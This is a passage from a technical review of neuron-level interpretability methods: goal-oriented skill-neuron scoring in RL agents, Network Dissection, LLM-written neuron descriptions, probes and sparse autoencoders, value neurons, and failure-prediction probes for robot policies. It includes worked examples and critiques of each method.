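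If success is defined for each step, C matches it on all 1,000 steps and scores 1. D matches it on the last 100 steps of the first attempt and all 500 steps of the second, so it scores 0.6. If success is defined for the whole episode, all 500 steps of the first attempt count as successful. D then scores 1, and C scores 0.6 because it is inactive for the first 400 of those steps.

Marking success per step therefore favours neurons that respond to the finished task, such as an open drawer, while marking it per episode favours neurons whose activations differ between good and bad attempts from early on. The second group seems more interesting for understanding how an agent succeeds. However, the drawer task places the drawer at random, so D could easily reflect only that the agent finds some drawer positions easier than others.

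Marking each episode as a success or failure also requires a rule for what counts as success. Under the Farama Foundation's rule, an episode succeeds if the success condition holds at any time step. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) uses a stricter rule, meant to be closer to how robots work in practice, that requires the condition to hold at the final time step. A robot that opens the drawer and then knocks it shut succeeds under the first rule but fails under the second.

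The length of the recording also matters with either way of marking success. The Farama Foundation's example code ends an episode as soon as the flag becomes 1. If a researcher recorded activations with this code and marked success per step, each successful episode would contain only one successful step, the last, and a neuron such as C would have almost no time to be active. If the recording continued after the drawer opened, successful steps could easily outnumber the others.

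### Returns in Atari

Atari has no success flag, so Lan and colleagues use the episode return, which they collected with standard software (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.record_episode_statistics*). The software adds up the rewards during an episode and reports the total when the episode ends. A researcher therefore has to assign the return to the earlier steps afterward, which gives all steps of a game the same $q(t)$.

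In Pong, for example, the agent moves a paddle to keep the ball out of its own goal and get it into the opponent's. If the agent plays an above-average game but misses the ball three times, the steps just before each miss still count as good performance. A neuron that is active only when the agent is about to miss would get a low score, because even in bad games most steps don't come just before a miss. Neurons score higher when their activations differ for long stretches between high-scoring and low-scoring games.

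Neurons that predict the return could include some that respond to how far the game has progressed. In Bank Heist, the player robs banks in one maze-like city after another. A neuron that responds to the look of a later city will be highly active mostly in games where the agent has survived long enough to get there. It could therefore predict the return well even if it plays no part in robbing banks or avoiding the police.

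The algorithm compares each return with the average for the same run, so it doesn't need a common scale for different games. In Pong, a random player averages −20.7 points and a human player 9.3, while in Bank Heist they average 14.2 and 734.4. Lan and colleagues rescale returns to summarise results across games, but shifting and stretching all of a game's returns this way wouldn't change any neuron's score.

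However, the average can be misleading within a game because the formula averages over steps, so long episodes count for more than short ones. Suppose an agent plays one episode of 4,000 steps with a return of 1,000 and three episodes of 1,000 steps with returns of 500, 100 and 100. The average of the four returns is 425, but the average over all 7,000 steps is about 671. The episode with a return of 500 is better than the average episode, yet all its steps count as poor performance.

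Comparing returns with their average also discards most of the information in them. With a threshold of 671, the algorithm treats returns of 100 and 500 alike. A correlation between activation and return, like the kind Zhao and colleagues later used for language models, would distinguish them but would also be more sensitive to an occasional extremely good game.

### One run or several agents

The preprint's description of the method differs from its mathematics in another way. The text describes comparing activations between agents that perform differently, but the formula compares the steps of one evaluation run, in which the agent's weights stay the same.

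Within one run, a neuron's activation changes only because the agent's situation changes. A well-trained agent and an earlier, less skilled version of it also differ in their weights, so a neuron whose average activation rose during training would be more active in the better agent even if it had nothing to do with the improvement. Comparing agents trained from separate random starting points would make even less sense, because the 17th neuron of one agent has no particular relation to the 17th neuron of the other.

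Comparing several agents would provide more failures than testing a single trained agent. In Lan and colleagues' settings, training on a Meta-World task finishes at a success rate of 0.9, and their procedure identifies the skill neurons after that. The settings also list 100,000 environment steps for testing. If an evaluation run is that long and episodes last 500 steps, it contains 200 episodes, and an agent with a success rate of 90 per cent fails in about 20 of them. If success is marked per episode, the score would depend heavily on those 20. The imbalance between successes and failures also makes it easier for a neuron to score highly by chance.

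If an agent succeeds on every step, the score no longer measures anything about success. The mean of the metric is then 1 and no step can be above it, so a neuron's accuracy is just the share of steps on which its activation is not above its own mean. A neuron that is inactive on 95 per cent of the steps and active on the rest would score 0.95. The same happens if the agent always fails, because the mean is then 0 and no step is above it.

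### What the rule inherits from language models

Lan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' work on language models, and the two scoring rules are similar enough to compare line by line.

| | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One case | a labelled sentence, with the activation on one soft-prompt token | one time step |
| Baseline activation | mean over the training set | mean over the evaluation run |
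| Outcome | the label, 0 or 1 | whether the metric is above its mean |
| Where agreements count | a separate validation set | the evaluation run |
| Opposite pattern | counts equally | counts equally |
| Combining scores | best prompt token, averaged over five prompts | not needed |
| Skill neurons | top of the ranking, with the number depending on the experiment | top of the ranking, usually a fifth |

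The rule is essentially the same in both cases. When the outcome is binary, the new metric threshold makes no difference as long as the run contains both successes and failures.

The reinforcement learning version has no soft prompt, and therefore no search over 127 tokens. A neuron in a Meta-World agent has just one activation per step, because the input is a single list of numbers rather than a series of tokens. This makes the score simpler and less open to luck, because it is not the best of 127 results.

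The agent version of the rule also lacks the check for consistency. Wang and colleagues could average a neuron's score over five prompts because the language model stayed frozen, so it was the same neuron each time. Lan and colleagues trained their agents with three random seeds, but each seed produces a different network, so a neuron's scores can't be averaged across the three. They could still have scored the neurons of one agent on several independent runs. A separate run would also have served as a validation set, which the agent version lacks.

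The largest change from a language model that classifies reviews is that an agent influences the outcome. It also influences which cases go into the score. If it moves its hand to the handle quickly, the run will contain many steps at the handle and few on the way there. If it gets better at the task, failures become rarer and may be of a different kind, so a neuron's score can change even if its response to any given situation stays the same.

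The order of events also matters, because a neuron's activation may reflect earlier progress or contribute to later progress. But the score does not depend on order, so shuffling the steps of an evaluation run, while keeping each activation paired with its outcome, would leave every neuron's score unchanged.

A neuron that becomes active just before the drawer opens can therefore score nearly the same as one that becomes active just after. A researcher could separate them by scoring only the steps before the first success and using the episode's eventual outcome as the metric. If the agent succeeded in half of the cases, the second neuron would then score no better than chance, because it is inactive until the drawer is open. A neuron that still scored well would predict success in advance, but researchers would have to change its activation to find out whether the agent needs it to succeed.

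## Methods that start from the inputs that trigger a neuron

A neuron in the drawer agent with a predictivity score of 0.9 might respond to how far the drawer is open, to how the gripper holds the handle, or to a drawer position that makes the task easy. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Input-based methods try to distinguish them by looking for the inputs that activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the aim as approximating, in terms people can understand, the function from the network's input to the neuron's activation.

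Other people can check a description of the inputs that trigger a neuron. If a researcher claims that a neuron detects aeroplanes, anyone with access to the network can give it new pictures with and without aeroplanes and compare the neuron's activations. The approach doesn't require a definition of success, so it works even for an agent that succeeds at every step, where a predictivity score would have no failures to compare with the successes. It can also reveal that a score is misleading, for example if a highly predictive neuron turns out to respond only to easy drawer positions.

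### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how well a neuron in an image network matches a concept. The researchers put together Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, their parts, materials, colours and other concepts. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the labels for a picture of a bedroom show exactly which pixels belong to the lamp. The method then treats each neuron as a detector for one of these concepts.

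The neurons are the channels of the convolutional layers. The method runs the network on all the images and finds the threshold $T_k$ that neuron $k$ exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in its activation maps. Since the maps are coarser than the images, it enlarges them to full size by interpolation. It then marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$, which the method compares with $L_c(x)$, the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$:

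$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Intersection over union is the number of pixels covered by both the neuron's masks and the concept, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. If a neuron's masks cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 600 pixels are in both, the union has 1,200 pixels and the score is 0.5. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If a neuron scores above 0.04 for several concepts, they use the concept with the highest score.

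Plain accuracy, the share of pixels on which the mask and the labels agree, can be misleading when a concept is rare. If lamps cover 1 per cent of all pixels, a neuron whose mask is always empty has an accuracy of 99 per cent but an intersection over union of 0. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of this kind by removing half of a concept's labels at random, or by adding false labels until there were twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. Intersection over union passed both tests and plain accuracy failed both, because accuracy depends mostly on inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. The goal-oriented score is also an accuracy, so it has a similar weakness when successes are much more common than failures, or much rarer.

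In 2020, Bau, Zhu and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. This time they set the threshold at the top 1 per cent of activations and used a separate vision model to mark 1,825 concepts. Neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer matched aeroplanes best, although the training data had no label for aeroplanes, only for scenes such as airfields and hangars. They then tested the neuron on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs. A threshold on its highest activation in each picture separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else.

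The same neuron's intersection over union with aeroplanes was only 9.0 per cent. Scores for rare objects are low partly because the method's threshold makes every neuron's masks cover about 1 per cent of the total area. If aeroplanes covered 0.2 per cent of the total area, even masks that included every aeroplane would score at most 20 per cent.

In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues also had people judge the labels. Raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people for the neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network. Network Dissection did worse in the first layer, at 37 per cent against 82 per cent, because Broden has few concepts that fit the simple patterns there. The method can only find concepts that are in its data set, so a neuron that responds perfectly to something nobody has labelled gets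 a low score.

Another experiment from 2017 is relevant to all research that treats single neurons as meaningful, including research on skill neurons. Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 neurons of a layer with random mixtures of them. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, so a network could classify images just as well from the mixtures as from the original neurons. But the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent. It should have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in any combination of neurons.

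A neuron can match a concept well without the network depending on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which removing neurons selective for one class hurt overall performance no more than removing others.

### Descriptions of neurons in language models

For language models, researchers can define a concept with example sentences instead of labelled pixels, as Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff did to find "expert" units. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons that reflect where a place is or when something happened. As in Network Dissection, researchers have to choose the concept before the search begins.

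OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also from 2023, dropped this requirement by having GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in the smaller model GPT-2. The procedure runs GPT-2 on a large set of texts and collects the passages on which a neuron is most active. GPT-4 receives these passages with the activations and writes a short description, for example that the neuron responds to words about the military. In a separate step, GPT-4 receives only the description and some passages and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

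According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons had a correlation of at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions failed to capture what the neurons did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4's scores gave the most confidence, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested.

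The choice of test passages is part of the problem. OpenAI scored descriptions on a mixture of random passages and passages that activate the neuron very strongly. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, but its description is "animals". The description fits all the strongly activating passages, and few of the random passages may mention other animals, so the mistake hardly lowers the score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passes their two tests when the inputs are a representative sample, but fails to detect overly general descriptions when half of the inputs are chosen for having the highest activations.

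Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which a single description can't cover well. One remedy, described in *Circuit Insights* (2025), is to sort texts from the top 1 per cent of activations into five groups by meaning and write a description for each group. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of groups vary and then have a language model revise each description several times, using the description's score as feedback. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, though these counts depend on how the clustering algorithm divides the texts. For Llama, the average correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 across layers without revision, and from 0.39 to 0.52 with it.

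Correlations are also hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalyzed OpenAI's data for 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the data list the five passages with the highest activations first. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and the text and predicts that the neuron is active throughout the first five passages and inactive in all others. Its average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 did not have access to the order of the passages, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4 exploited that order. But a correlation of 0.2 on such data is not by itself evidence that a description is good.

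The descriptions do carry some information, however. When Chen had another model make the predictions, it scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and only 0.017 when they were shuffled among neurons. Comparing the real score with a shuffled one seems a sensible minimum check before relying on automated descriptions.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry more generally that language models now both write and grade the descriptions, with no known right answers to check them against. Their system collects descriptions from several models, gives each description several scores, and helps people decide which cases to inspect. They tested it on features learned from the activations of many neurons together, but descriptions of single neurons have the same problem.

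### Concepts inside agents

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the Cultural General Intelligence Team trained agents to learn a route by watching another player. A simulated landscape contains several coloured spheres. The agent gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each mistake, but it doesn't know the order in advance. An expert demonstrates the route and later disappears, after which a good agent continues on its own.

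The team found neurons in the agent that encode social information and goal states, and describe them as strikingly interpretable. The social neurons are perhaps less surprising because the network was also trained to predict the position of the nearest other player, which it didn't receive as an input.

Suppose one such neuron is active whenever the expert is present. An agent that has learned the route well collects points at about the same rate before and after the expert leaves, so this neuron would predict success poorly. It could still be one of the most useful for understanding how the agent learns from others.

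Most environments for agents have no labelled concepts. An agent may receive its height as the number 0.6, with no indication of whether that is high or low. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed concepts from such numbers. One of their agents plays LunarLander, a game of landing a small spacecraft. The agent's inputs are the craft's position, velocity, angle and speed of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground.

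Jiang and colleagues divided each continuous input into four ranges, placing the boundaries where the agent's estimate of future return changed the most. The ranges for vertical velocity, for example, roughly correspond to fast descent, slow descent, hovering and ascent. They then combined the ranges into formulas using "and", "or" and "not", and searched for the formula that best matched the states in which a neuron was active. The measure of the match is again intersection over union, here called Jaccard similarity and computed over states instead of pixels. To keep the search manageable, they extended only the ten best formulas at each stage.

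For neuron 19, the best formula was "the left leg touches the ground and the right leg touches the ground", which scored 0.984. In an agent that plays the card game Blackjack, a neuron mostly active for hands worth 17 to 21 scored 0.92. Both descriptions are short and easy to check.

High scores don't always come with such clear descriptions. Neuron 41 in the LunarLander agent scored 0.999, but its formula has five conditions, including a great height, a high sideways velocity and a right leg off the ground. Jiang and colleagues summarise it as a "high-energy" state. A formula with many alternatives can also score well because it is true in most states and the neuron is usually active. If a neuron is active in 90 per cent of states, a formula that is true in every state scores 0.9. Reporting how often each neuron is active along with its score would therefore help.

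Jiang and colleagues also changed the inputs to test their descriptions. When they changed a Blackjack hand from 20 to 14, the neuron for high hands became inactive and the agent took another card instead of stopping. They regard this as evidence that the explanations are causal. The result supports the claim that the hand's value determines the neuron's activation. But changing the hand can affect every neuron in the network, so the agent might have taken another card even if this neuron had stayed active.

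The method may also work less well on larger agents. Jiang and colleagues found that the average match between neurons and formulas fell as they made the layers wider. They chose to analyze a network with 64 units per layer, one-twelfth the width of the drawer agent's hidden layers.

### Two neurons in a drawer-opening agent

A hypothetical drawer-opening agent makes ten attempts of 100 steps each and succeeds in five. In every attempt, its hand touches the handle from step 41 until the end. In the successful attempts, the drawer is open from step 81 onwards.

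The contact neuron has an activation of 1 when the hand touches the handle and 0 otherwise. The approach neuron is active when the hand is high enough to hook its fingers behind the handle. In the successful attempts, the hand is high enough from step 31 onwards. In the failed ones, it always comes in too low and presses against the front of the handle, so the approach neuron is never active.

The table compares the two neurons. The first two rows give the intersection over union, counted in steps. For the last row, every step of a successful attempt counts as a success.

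| | Contact neuron | Approach neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with "the hand touches the handle" | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Overlap with "the drawer is open" | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Predictivity score for success | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The contact neuron is active on exactly the 600 steps with contact, so its overlap with that concept is 1. The approach neuron is active on 350 steps, of which 300 involve contact. Since 650 steps have contact, an active approach neuron, or both, this neuron's overlap with contact is 300/650, or 0.46.

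For the predictivity score, the contact neuron's activation matches the outcome on the 60 contact steps of each successful attempt and the 40 steps without contact in each failed one. This gives 500 matches in 1,000 steps, which is no better than guessing. The approach neuron's activation matches on 70 steps of each successful attempt and all 100 steps of each failed one, for a total of 850.

A researcher using an input-based method with these two concepts would rank the contact neuron first and describe it perfectly. The approach neuron would get the same label, "the hand touches the handle", because that is the better of its two matches. This label is wrong for every failed attempt, where the hand touches the handle but the neuron is inactive. Adding the height of the hand to the list of concepts would solve this, but somebody would have to think of it. Even then, the two perfect matches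 would not show that only one of the neurons distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones.

The goal-oriented method finds the approach neuron without any list of concepts, but it misses any neuron that behaves the same way in good and bad attempts, even if the agent needs it. It gives the contact neuron the lowest possible score, though the agent may well need that neuron, perhaps to start pulling once its hand has reached the handle. If engineers protected only the most predictive neurons while the agent learned a new task, the contact neuron could change and the agent could forget how to open the drawer.

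Both approaches turn a neuron's activation at each step into a yes or no and compare it with a yes-or-no label. A researcher could therefore add "this attempt succeeds" to the list of concepts. The overlap with that concept would be 0.70 for the approach neuron and 0.38 for the contact neuron. The predictivity score ranks the two neurons in the same order, so the choice of label matters more here than the choice of formula.

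One way to combine them is to rank neurons by predictivity and then study what activates those at the top. For the approach neuron, a researcher could collect all the steps with contact and compare those where the neuron is active with those where it isn't. This would reveal the difference in hand height, and would also show whether the neuron only responded to drawers in easy positions. To avoid discarding the contact neuron, the researcher could also list the parts of the task that every attempt requires, such as reaching and touching the handle, and keep the neurons whose activity best matches them.

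Existing work already partly achieves such combinations. Jiang and colleagues use the agent's estimates of future return to define their concepts, but they don't rank neurons by success. In 2020, Bau and colleagues identified the four neurons whose removal most reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, then looked up those neurons' concepts, which were snow, mountains, houses and trees.

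### The comparison that is missing

In *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Zhang and colleagues contrast their goal-oriented method with approaches that focus on the inputs that trigger a neuron, citing Bau and colleagues (2020) and Gurnee and Tegmark as examples. They write that their experiments show the goal-oriented method "can better identify neurons that are truly encoding task-specific RL skills".

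However, the main text of their paper compares goal-oriented selection only with choosing neurons at random. In one test, an agent alternated between learning to open and to close a drawer while the training method protected the selected neurons. The average success rate was 0.96 with goal-oriented selection and 0.72 with random selection. This is evidence that choosing neurons by their predictivity score finds more useful ones than choosing at random, but it doesn't show how selecting neurons by their inputs would have compared.

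The paper also compares the complete training method with seven others. Two of these treat neurons or groups of neurons differently depending on the task, but neither selects neurons by the inputs that activate them. The complete methods also differ in more than their choice of neurons.

A direct test would keep the agent, the training method and the number of protected neurons the same, and change only how researchers select the neurons. For the drawer tasks, the input-based method could select the neurons that best match concepts such as contact with the handle and the position of the drawer. Researchers would have to fix the list of concepts before seeing any results, so that they couldn't adjust it to favor either method. A third group, with half its neurons from each method, would test whether neurons like the contact neuron are also worth protecting.

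## Methods that look for success in groups of neurons and learned features

In the drawer example, the approach neuron responded only to the height of the hand. Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, and a skill may depend on a pattern across many neurons, none of which predicts success well on its own. Some researchers therefore think that a single neuron is often the wrong unit to study, and look instead at groups of neurons or at directions in a layer's activation space.

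### Superposition

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is any property of the situation that the network represents, such as whether the gripper is closed. A layer of 768 neurons could represent only 768 features if each feature had its own neuron. Representing each feature as a pattern of activations across several neurons makes room for many more, but each neuron then takes part in several patterns.

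For example, two neurons can represent three things a drawer agent's hand might be doing. Suppose a recording has 300 steps, 100 for each, and the agent succeeds only when its fingers are hooked behind the handle.

| What the hand is doing | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving above the drawer | 1 | 0 | 1 | failure |
| pressing against the front of the handle | 0 | 1 | 1 | failure |
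| hooked behind the handle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | success |

Neuron 1 has a mean activation of about 0.57, so it is above its mean in the first and third rows. This matches the outcome on 200 of the 300 steps, which gives a predictivity score of 0.67. Neuron 2 has the same score, but always predicting failure would be equally accurate. Together, however, the two neurons predict success perfectly, because their sum is above 1.2 exactly when the fingers are hooked.

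This arrangement works only because the hand does one thing at a time. If it did the first two things at once, both activations would be 1, which would look like a stronger version of the third pattern. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations, while leaving the network itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

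$$\phi(z) = w^\top z + b$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains one weight per neuron and $b$ is a constant. In the example above, weights of 1 and 1 with $b = -1.2$ give a positive number exactly when the agent succeeds. The classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to all 4,096 units of their review-writing network was also a linear probe.

Training a probe requires examples labelled with the quantity it should read. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a set of $m$ directions, usually more than the layer has neurons, and tries to rebuild each list of activations $x$ from only a few of them:

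$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of learned feature $i$, $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises feature activity, so that most features stay at zero. The two-neuron example shows why the second term can undo superposition. When both activations are 0.7, the autoencoder could rebuild them by combining 0.7 of the first pattern with 0.7 of the second, which gives a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. Learning a separate direction for the third pattern lowers the penalty to $1\lambda$ for the same activations.

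The result is a list of unlabeled directions, so researchers then have to find out what each one responds to, as they do with neurons.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Researchers can also use probes to find how many neurons are needed to predict success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, then removed most of the probes' inputs. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream, the vector that represents a token and that each layer updates by adding its output. Wang and colleagues looked for neurons in the feed-forward networks instead.

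The quantity that the probe predicts is the value of the text so far, meaning the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. This is what a critic estimates in a reinforcement-learning agent. The probe $V$ is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. During training, it makes a prediction after every token, and the training procedure minimises the sum of the squares of these errors:

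$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) \quad \text{between tokens}, \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{end}} = r - V(s_T) \quad \text{at the end}$$

Here $s_t$ is the text after $t$ tokens, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma$ is just below 1. If the probe predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 in turn and the answer is wrong, the errors are roughly 0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. This method, called temporal-difference learning, pushes each prediction towards the next and the last one towards the outcome. Xu and colleagues prefer it to fitting every prediction directly to the outcome, because a probe fitted directly to the outcome might rely on fixed properties of the question.

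Xu and colleagues prune the probe by summing the absolute weights that connect each coordinate to the hidden layer and removing the coordinates with the smallest sums. They then test the prediction at the end of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC on two sets of mathematics problems stayed roughly level until only about 1 per cent of the coordinates remained. They call these remaining coordinates value neurons. The curves were similar in Llama and Phi models.

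A level curve shows that a small group is enough, but other small groups might do just as well, as the larger random groups did in Vankadaru and colleagues' work on hallucinations. Xu and colleagues' pruning curves include no comparison with random coordinates.

The predictions were also not very accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, even though Xu and colleagues used the best pruning level in each case. Question length alone gave 0.62, and a linear probe on the whole hidden state gave 0.60. For the smallest model, question length beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. On another set of problems, where the probe could use the finished answer, its AUC was mostly above 0.8.

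Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. The table gives averages over four layers.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 75.2 |
| value neurons | 20.3 |
| random | 74.6 |
| chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4 |
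| largest weights | 71.6 |
| chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the layer, with accuracy ranging from 37.0 per cent in layer 2 to 1.2 per cent in layer 5. In layer 2, the same intervention lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on the science questions of ARC. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another.

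These effects are large, but Xu and colleagues describe them as preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large, and a probe trained on other answers might select different neurons. In four further comparisons in layer 2, which used coordinates chosen using earlier work on unusual activations and weights, the effects were smaller, and the largest was a drop of 9.4 points on MATH500. Long answers may also be easier to disrupt, since a solution to a mathematics problem has many steps at which an error can occur, while the name of a person or place has few.

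Dopamine neurons, named after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards, track changes in value. To find them, Xu and colleagues divide an answer into paragraphs and have the model complete it several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that point. If 3 of 8 completions are correct before a paragraph and 7 of 8 after it, the paragraph has raised the estimated value by 0.5. They then train a second probe on changes larger than 0.3, predicting each change from the average activations during the paragraph, and prune the probe in the same way.

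One such neuron, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaked where the model found a key step and dipped where it made a mistake. These are selected examples, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.281 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. Still, when three models generated four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest, their average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when they picked at random.

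Pruning a probe selects neurons differently from scoring them one at a time, because each weight depends on what the other inputs already provide. If ten neurons carry the same signal, a ranking by predictivity puts all ten at the top, while a probe may divide the weight among them or put most of it on one. In the two-neuron example, scoring by predictivity would exclude both neurons, while a probe would keep both. However, a neuron with a large weight may not predict success by itself. Weights also depend on scale, since an input with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

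### Predicting when a robot will fail

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models are much bigger than the drawer agent's networks and have to recognise objects from pixels, so they have more to represent.

The predictivity score needs both successes and failures, but failures on a real robot can be expensive to collect. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid this by training a linear probe only on successful demonstrations. For step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps, the probe learns to predict the share of time remaining, $1 - t/T$. When the robot later attempts the task, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with what would be normal at that time:

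$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the demonstrations. If they take 200 steps on average, then 25 per cent of the task should remain at step 150. An estimate of 60 per cent gives a score of 0.35, meaning that the robot is behind, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

They tested this on the model $\pi_{0.5}$ with 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks, followed by 600 attempts, half of which failed. The AUC for separating failed attempts from successful ones was 0.909. SAFE, which also learns from failures, reached 0.930 with 300 additional failed attempts. On tasks left out of the training data, the two were about equal, at 0.900 and 0.896.

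Some of this accuracy could come from the formula's use of elapsed time. Even if a probe always estimated 0.5, the score would keep rising, so an attempt that ran until the time limit would get a higher maximum than one that succeeded and ended early. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare their probe with a constant estimate. Elapsed time can't explain all of the accuracy, though, because the same formula reached 0.93 with a probe on the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$ but only 0.61 with one on those of Robometer, a model that judges progress from robot videos.

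On a real robot arm, the AUC for recognising failed time steps varied between tasks. It was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets but 0.26, well below chance, for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are hard to see and may hardly affect the activations. They report an average of 0.78 for the six tasks, but the six values they list average 0.72. Each task had only 20 attempts, so the individual results are uncertain.

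Learned features might indicate what went wrong as well as predict failure, whereas a probe may only predict it. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by the model OpenVLA at ten simulated household tasks, of which 51.6 per cent succeeded. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations from the model's lowest layer, averaged over the image tokens. The autoencoder keeps the 64 most active features for each input and sets the others to zero. For each time step, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the eventual outcome from average activity over the last 40 steps.

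On 95 attempts not used for training, the AUC was 0.81 with learned features and 0.80 with the original activations. In the first 80 steps, it was already 0.68. Some of this predictive power could come from recognising the task, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts to put a book in a desk organiser but only 12 per cent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove.

Predicting a failure is of little use if it is too late to prevent it. To find when that happens, Rogers and colleagues restored saved states of the simulator and let the policy continue from each several times. They define the point of no return as the first tested state where the policy recovers in at most 10 per cent of the continuations, both from that state and from every later tested state. Before that point, the AUC for predicting failure was 0.71 with learned features and 0.65 with the original activations,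 but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The table shows how this works out for alarms at different thresholds.

| Alarm when predicted failure probability reaches | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

None of these settings seems good enough to run a robot unattended, since the monitor either interrupts many successful attempts or misses most failures.

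For each feature, Rogers and colleagues selected the 30 attempts in which its average activity over 40 steps reached the highest values. The 30 attempts for feature 480 came from four tasks, and 29 of them failed. This feature was most active when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was supposed to pick up. Of the 30 attempts for feature 1,578, 28 succeeded. That feature tended to be active when the robot was carrying an object towards a basket, so it may reflect progress the robot has already made.

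This procedure is a goal-oriented method applied to learned features. Unlike the predictivity score, it considers only attempts in which a feature is very active. A feature that is active in 30 failures and inactive in 200 other failures would rate as excellent under this procedure, but its predictivity score would be lower because of the 200.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) name features before using them to detect failures. They fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next", and the simulator records when each is true. A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept is true. The name must pass the same test on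 new attempts.

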